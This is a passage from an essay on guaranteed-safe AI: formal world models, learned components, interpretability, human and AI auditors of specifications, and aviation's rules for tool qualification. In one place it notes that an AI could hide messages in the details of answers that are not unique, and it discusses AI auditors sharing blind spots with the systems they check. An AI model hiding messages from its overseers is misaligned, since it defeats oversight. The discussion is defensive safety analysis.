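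This is less of a problem for formal models when people can shorten the inventory, as they often can on a grid. The operator can require every new installation to stay connected down to 49 hertz and test a sample of them. Engineers can also divide the work. One team proves that a substation will cope as long as its supply stays within stated limits, and another proves that the network keeps the supply within those limits, so neither has to know the details of the other's equipment. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and Dalrymple expects to rely on it heavily.

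### People as part of the world

Customers are part of the grid too. Ammann says her approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths out their differences. Suppose a million households each have a 2-kilowatt kettle with a one-in-ten chance of being on at a given moment. If the households decide independently, about 100,000 kettles will be on, drawing 200 megawatts. The number will hardly ever differ from that by more than 1,500 kettles, or 3 megawatts, so an engineer can predict the total very well without knowing what any one household will do.

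But people do not always decide independently. If half the households put the kettle on when a football match ends, demand jumps to 1,000 megawatts. A grid operator can plan for this by looking up the time of the match. It would be harder to plan for an AI system that sends every household the same message about cheap electricity, because the system's own actions would violate the independence assumption in its safety proof.

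Predicting individuals is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be a general intelligence. They propose listing a person's possible actions without assigning probabilities. This works for the warehouse worker, whose movements are easy to bound. It works badly for someone reading a chatbot's advice, because a list of everything the reader might do next would include every kind of harm, and the verifier would have to block every answer. Ammann accepts this and doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots.

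One alternative is to restrict what can reach the person. Ammann suggests asking an AI system only for solutions it can prove are correct and unique. If there is only one acceptable answer, the system's only choice is whether to give it, so it can't hide a message in the details. The model then needs to contain very little about human psychology. But someone has to write specifications strict enough to leave a single answer, and Dalrymple estimates that this is possible for tasks that produce between 5 and 12 per cent of economic output.

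The list of permitted DNA sequences and the rule that solar installations must stay connected work in a similar way. In each case, people make the model valid partly by changing the world to fit it. This option didn't exist in speech recognition, where programs had to handle whatever people said, and it gives models built for safety assurance an advantage over the hand-built systems in Sutton's history. But it works only for some tasks, and a competitor that offers no guarantee can sell its systems for the others as well.

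Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if the world is predictable enough for the AI systems people fear most to carry out complicated plans reliably, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate model of it. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous system needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's own model might also be a vast neural network that no one can read, in which case its success would be evidence for Sutton's view.

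### Learned parts in a formal model

Dalrymple would allow neural networks in the reasoning, provided the proof shows that their error is small. He points out that it can be very hard to solve the equations for a flowing liquid but easy to check how closely a proposed solution satisfies them.

The transformer shows how such a check can work. Suppose it cools at 0.5 degrees an hour for each degree it is warmer than the air. A neural network proposes a curve for its temperature over the next day. The curve starts at the right temperature, and a verifier establishes that its slope never differs by more than 0.5 degrees an hour from what the cooling law requires. This slope error can widen the gap between the curve and the true solution by at most 0.5 degrees an hour, while the cooling law narrows the gap at 0.5 degrees an hour for each degree of difference. At a gap of 1 degree, the narrowing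 is as fast as the largest possible widening, so the curve is never wrong by more than 1 degree, however the network produced it.

Dalrymple's rule is harder to apply where small differences grow. If the system pushed nearby curves apart as fast as the transformer pulls them together, a network that satisfied the equation just as closely could be off by more than 160,000 degrees at the end of the day. It would still be easy to check how well a solution fits the equation, but a close fit would be little evidence that the solution is accurate. Ammann therefore excludes problems dominated by chaos. Dalrymple says that no model will forecast the weather 15 years ahead, and that proofs should aim at broader claims, such as limits that follow from the total energy available.

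The check also compares the network only with the cooling law. If dirt has blocked the transformer's cooling fins, the law's constant is wrong and the network will reproduce the error.

If nobody knows the equations, engineers can compare a learned model with measurements instead. Suppose a network's forecasts of the transformer's temperature are within 2 degrees in all of 3,000 test hours. The engineers can add 2 degrees in each direction to every forecast and use the resulting range in a proof. This is a reasonable method, and Ghosh's data-centre model shows that a fitted model with an error bound can be useful in practice. But 3,000 hours can support only the claim that at most one forecast in a thousand will be off by more than 2 degrees, the same error rate that reduced a six-week guarantee to 37 per cent. That claim also applies only while conditions stay as they were during the test.

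Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to consider many theories, weighting each by how well it explains the data and how plausible it was to begin with. Training a network usually produces a single model, which may be confidently wrong about situations absent from its training data. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that calculating the weights exactly would usually take far too long, but a large neural network can learn to sample theories approximately in proportion to their weights. With more training, the weights the network gives theories should approach the correct ones, so more computation, the resource Sutton emphasises, improves the result.

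One theory about the solar installations is that they stay connected at any frequency, and another is that they disconnect below 49.3 hertz. If the frequency in the operator's records never fell below 49.6, both theories explain the data equally well. An ordinary network fitted to those records may never predict a mass disconnection, because the records don't contain one. A system that began by giving the second theory a weight of 20 per cent would keep that weight, and so would warn the operator against any action that might lower the frequency to 49.2.

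In the same example, more computation would bring the answer closer to 20 per cent, but it could not determine which theory was true. Someone would have to test an installation or read its manual to find out. If the network never generated the second theory, its estimate of the danger would be far too low, and nothing in the output would show that a theory was missing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to favour theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, so that people can inspect them. An engineer reading a list of theories about the grid might well notice that none of them mentioned solar power.

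### What precision costs

Suppose the grid's operator knows for certain only that demand in the next hour will be between 25 and 45 gigawatts. Guaranteeing supply across that range requires having 45 gigawatts of generation ready, much of which will usually go unused. A learned forecast predicts demand of 30 to 32 gigawatts, and actual demand falls outside the predicted range about once in a thousand hours. The operator would like to save money by preparing only 32 gigawatts.

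If the proof assumes that the forecast is correct, the guarantee fails as often as the forecast does, and the chance that it still holds falls to 37 per cent within six weeks. But the operator could instead pay some factories to accept automatic switches, which cut off their supply within a second or two if the frequency starts to fall. A bad forecast would then interrupt some production, but the grid's safety would depend on the switches, the reserve and the physical law governing spinning generators. Better forecasts would mean fewer interruptions and lower costs. The bitter lesson applies fully to this forecasting, and writing a model of demand by hand would be a waste of effort.

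The need for precision makes the Bitter Lesson apply again, but how much harm this causes depends on whether something simple can catch the learned model's mistakes, as switches can for the grid and brakes can for the robot. When an AI system advises a minister on economic policy, nobody can specify in advance which advice would do serious harm, and the harm may be impossible to undo. A proof that the advice was safe would have to assume an accurate model of how millions of people would respond, and the only models that might be accurate enough are learned.

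## Whether people must understand the model

A Go player who follows KataGo's advice without understanding it loses nothing, because the point of the move is to win. Sutton likewise treats human understanding as one means of getting results. But if understanding is part of the purpose of assurance, a minister who follows the advice of an economic model that people can't interpret may lose more than the Go player.

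### The surgeon with the higher cure rate

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described on Twitter a cancer patient choosing between a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. He asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. A ban would leave a hundred more patients uncured in every thousand. Human surgeons aren't transparent either. They can give reasons for an operation, but they can't say exactly how they recognise the edge of a tumour.

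On the facts Hinton gives, the AI surgeon is the better choice. But those facts include the cure rate, which somebody must already have measured. His example therefore starts with justified confidence in the surgeon, and the remaining question is whether an explanation is worth having as well. Measuring the cure rate is feasible for surgery, since a trial with 200 patients in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The patient also chooses for himself, and each failure harms one person. A chemical plant's worst failures, by contrast, are too rare to measure in a trial, the plant's neighbours didn't choose it, and a single failure could kill many of them.

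The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that people usually have to choose between accuracy and a model they can understand. Her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models…* argues that when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and medical history, a model people can understand is often about as accurate as one they can't. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

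Rudin also warns against using a second, simpler model to explain a black box. If the simpler model always agreed with the black box, it could replace it, and if it agrees only 90 per cent of the time, its explanations are wrong for one decision in ten.

Her argument is strong for courts and lenders, where using a model people can understand may sacrifice almost no accuracy. It is weaker for photographs and speech, two of the fields in Sutton's history, because the raw data have no meaningful columns. It also doesn't cover how much accuracy people should give up for a readable model when the two conflict.

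### Accepting, contesting and answering for a risk

The argument for making understanding part of the goal is that somebody must use the guarantee to decide whether the plant may run. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the assurance case as a way to support that decision and to let a wider group challenge it. An official who knows only that a reliable system approved the plant cannot weigh the reasons for the approval or tell when it no longer holds. If the official also knows that the guarantee assumes a heater of a certain strength, they have reason to question the guarantee when the heater is replaced.

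People harmed by a system need to be able to dispute its results. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls reported by Horizon, its accounting software. Faults in the software caused many of the shortfalls. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the accused had no way to inspect the software. Bloomfield and Rushby cite how hard it was to demonstrate Horizon's failures when they explain why engineers may have to treat a system's logs as critical.

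After a failure, someone also has to take responsibility and prevent the next one. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software pushed their noses down in response to a single faulty sensor. Investigators could identify the fault, so Boeing could redesign the software. If a neural network had caused the crashes, its developers might have been able to do little more than retrain and retest it.

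The opposing argument is that societies manage risk without much understanding of the technology involved. Nearly 4,000 years ago, the Code of Hammurabi prescribed death for a builder whose badly constructed house fell and killed its owner. That gave builders a reason to build well, even if the owner knew nothing about construction. Strict liability and insurance have a similar effect today. Passengers board aircraft without knowing how the flight controls work, and no single engineer understands a whole airliner.

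But liability works best when the harm is small enough to compensate and common enough to price, and a company cannot compensate a town that its plant has destroyed. Even a good safety record may not win public acceptance. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. By Hinton's reasoning, refusing such cars would be a terrible mistake, because it could mean 2,880 more deaths a year. But Diess was predicting how people would react, and a regulator has to take that reaction into account.

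The passengers' example does show that not everyone has to understand, and that nobody has to understand everything. The official who licenses the chemical tank must know what the guarantee claims and what it assumes, but need not understand the controller or the proof. Dalrymple's plan to have scientists audit the assumptions depends on this division of labour. A formal world model is also harder to hand over to machines than a controller is, because it consists of the assumptions the official is accepting.

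### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians argued about unreadable proofs long before AI systems could produce them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took about 1,200 hours to check.

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether this result counted as mathematical knowledge of the usual kind. He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and understand all of it. Nobody could do this with the computer's part, so people who accepted the theorem were relying on what amounted to an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal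 to a computer had the same form. People have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but that evidence comes from physics and engineering, not mathematics.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. If they find another way to check, they lose nothing essential. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and therefore on the empirical belief that whoever did them had done them correctly.

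Later events supported Teller. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that the proof assistant Coq could check in full, including the calculations. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, is even better evidence. After several years, its referees reported being 99 per cent certain that it was correct but unable to certify all of it. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade on a formal proof, finished in 2014, which allowed a small program to check what the referees could not. Aaronson's willingness to believe the proof of his own conjecture before he understood it fits the same pattern.

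Tymoczko was right that knowledge from computer proofs is partly empirical, as the bugs in Lean's kernel show. This is a reason to examine the kernel rather than read 17.4 million lines of proof.

In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston gave a different explanation for the unease about the proof of the four-colour theorem. He thought few people had doubted the theorem, but they lacked an understanding of why it is true, which would have helped them with other problems. A regulator seldom needs that understanding from a safety proof, but does need to read the theorem's statement correctly. The four-colour theorem can be stated in one sentence about maps that a child can follow, whereas the statement of a safety theorem includes a specification and a world model. The safety theorem's value as assurance therefore depends on how well people can find mistakes in both.

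### How well people find mistakes

Researchers who work on formal specifications often claim that people can interpret them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what must happen always, eventually or within a set time. None had tested the claim on anyone besides the paper's own authors.

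The researchers then tested 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification that limited what the blue team's robots could do. The robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red opponents. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win (making it valid), at least one would lose, or no plan could meet it. They first practised with feedback, then judged 30 cases each and earned more money for each correct answer.

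On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. Random guessing among three answers would have given about 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50 per cent.

The errors also tended to be dangerous ones. Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a warehouse robot must stay out of the forklift aisle for the first 20 seconds and reach the loading bay within 30. A reader who pictures the robot taking the long way round will approve the specification, but the robot could also wait 20 seconds and then cut through the aisle.

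Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly. The 13 participants who knew the subject well were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Earlier studies had tested only people with some training. In one that Siu and colleagues describe, computer scientists who knew the specification language Z often fell back on the habits of ordinary language, especially when a formula mentioned real things, as the formulas in a world model do. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) had students explain aloud how they read temporal logic formulas about a toy locomotive, to separate slips from misconceptions. Participants in that series of studies did better than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, but their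 task was easier. They only had to decide whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula, while an assurance auditor has to consider all possible sequences.

A larger set of experiments tested whether seeing how a model works helps people correct it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. The formula used either two or eight features of the flat.

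People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But they were no more inclined to follow it on ordinary flats, where they would have done better to copy its predictions than to adjust them.

The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula overvalued it badly. Participants who could see the formula corrected its estimate less than those who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screens. A repeat of the experiment with prices closer to the American average gave the same result.

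The researchers suspected that the details had distracted people from the flat itself, and two further experiments supported this. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note that the flat was unusual, and the harm from transparency almost disappeared.

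These results are evidence against assuming that people will find a model's errors just because they can read it. They are weaker evidence about professional audits, because the participants were mostly amateurs working for small sums on unfamiliar tasks, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real validation work. People can find errors in formal specifications when they have time and tools, as Fonseca and colleagues did over eight months with the three verified systems they studied.

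The experiments suggest ways to organise an audit. Auditors could write down what might go wrong before they open the model, as the price estimators did. Siu and colleagues propose showing people example behaviours alongside a specification, and asking them which of several specifications is valid rather than whether a single one is valid. They also suspect that practice in breaking rules may be more useful than practice in writing them.

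Employing more auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a given error. If they work independently, the chance that ten of them all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. But if one error in ten follows from a belief that everybody in the profession shares, even a thousand auditors will miss that error. Most participants in the study by Siu and colleagues shared a weakness of this kind, the tendency to approve.

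### AI systems as auditors

If people are poor auditors, a follower of Sutton would give the job to machines. Some evidence about how well machines would do it comes from safety research, where the quality of an idea is also hard to verify. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer.

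Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53 per cent, barely above chance. Keeping only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion raised agreement to 68 per cent. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five left 92 pairs and raised agreement to 77 per cent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of these pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

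With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. The test also measures agreement with people rather than correctness, so a model that noticed a flaw every researcher had missed would lose a point.

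Models do much better when they can test their ideas and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the experimental computation, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

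Looking for a missing hazard in a world model is more like judging proposals than running experiments, because the auditor usually gets no sign that a hazard is missing. Researchers at Anthropic make a similar distinction. They consider their own automated researchers comparatively safe because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, and they cite an argument that automation is more dangerous where checking relies on flawed human judgement.

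An AI auditor may also miss the same errors as the AI system that wrote the model, especially if the two are copies of each other. Current models still fall short of professionals at some real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

People can check a specific flaw that an AI auditor reports without having to trust the auditor. For example, if an AI system reports that the warehouse specification lets the robot wait and then cross the aisle, anyone can confirm it in a minute. But people have to trust a report that the specification has no such gaps, unless the system supplies a proof, and a proof would need its own model. AI auditors can therefore add a great deal to an audit by finding flaws, even while nobody can rely on their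 approval. They are already useful for this, as Claude Opus 5.5 was when it searched for the false rules that Pan and colleagues had planted.

An explicit model can still be unreadable to people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games by writing their mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it invented. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. These rules are a symbolic world model that a general method produced without human help, but a regulator probably could not read them. Another AI system could translate them, but the regulator would then be auditing the translation instead of the model itself.

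Developers can keep a learned model readable by restricting the form it may take. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models of a vehicle or machine, each a short set of differential equations with a safety proof attached. The controller takes only actions that are safe under every candidate, and it discards a candidate when its predictions fail. The method can also use data to propose new equations, revising the proof along with them. An engineer can still read whatever the system has learned. But the safety guarantee depends on one of the candidates being correct, and restricting the form may rule out a correct model.

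### What aviation does about tools it cannot trust

Aircraft makers have long used software that few of their engineers understand in detail, including the compilers that turn readable programs into machine code. DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software, sets the rules for such tools. Developers must qualify a tool, which means giving specific evidence that it can be trusted, if it replaces, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires without anyone verifying its output. If they verify the output, they can use the tool without qualifying it.

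Developers seldom qualify compilers because they test the compiled program against its requirements, which should expose compiler errors. For the most critical software, they must also examine any machine code that they cannot trace to the source code.

When a tool does need qualification, the effort depends on the harm it could do. A tool whose output becomes part of the flight software could insert an error, so for the most critical software, the tool's developers have to meet demands similar to those for the flight software itself. A tool that only looks for errors could at worst miss one, so the demands are much lighter, though they increase if developers skip other checks because they rely on the tool.

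These rules suit having untrusted AI systems search for proofs and a small kernel check them. Nobody would have to qualify the AI systems, however they work, because the kernel verifies everything they produce. The kernel would need qualification, and it is small enough to get it. DO-333, the standard's supplement on formal methods, requires developers to justify the soundness of each method. It also requires them to describe and justify every assumption behind an analysis, which a checking program cannot do for them.

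The accident record suggests that the danger lies in the second duty. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, even though the industry uses very little formal proof. They attribute all the failures that did occur to the earlier work of establishing that the requirements deal with every hazard. Their example is the 737 MAX software, for which nobody had dealt properly with the possibility that one sensor would fail. More powerful proof search would have strengthened a step that was already working. However, this record comes from systems whose engineers understood the implementation, so verification may be less reliable when the system is a neural network.

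An AI system that writes world models would be the hardest tool to fit into these rules, because an omission in its output could make every later proof worthless and no program can compare that output with the world. Qualifying it at the strictest level would require a documented design that engineers can trace from requirements to code, which a language model doesn't have. Otherwise, people would have to verify what it writes, both on paper and against the plant, and apply a much stricter standard than the participants who judged the capture-the-flag robots.
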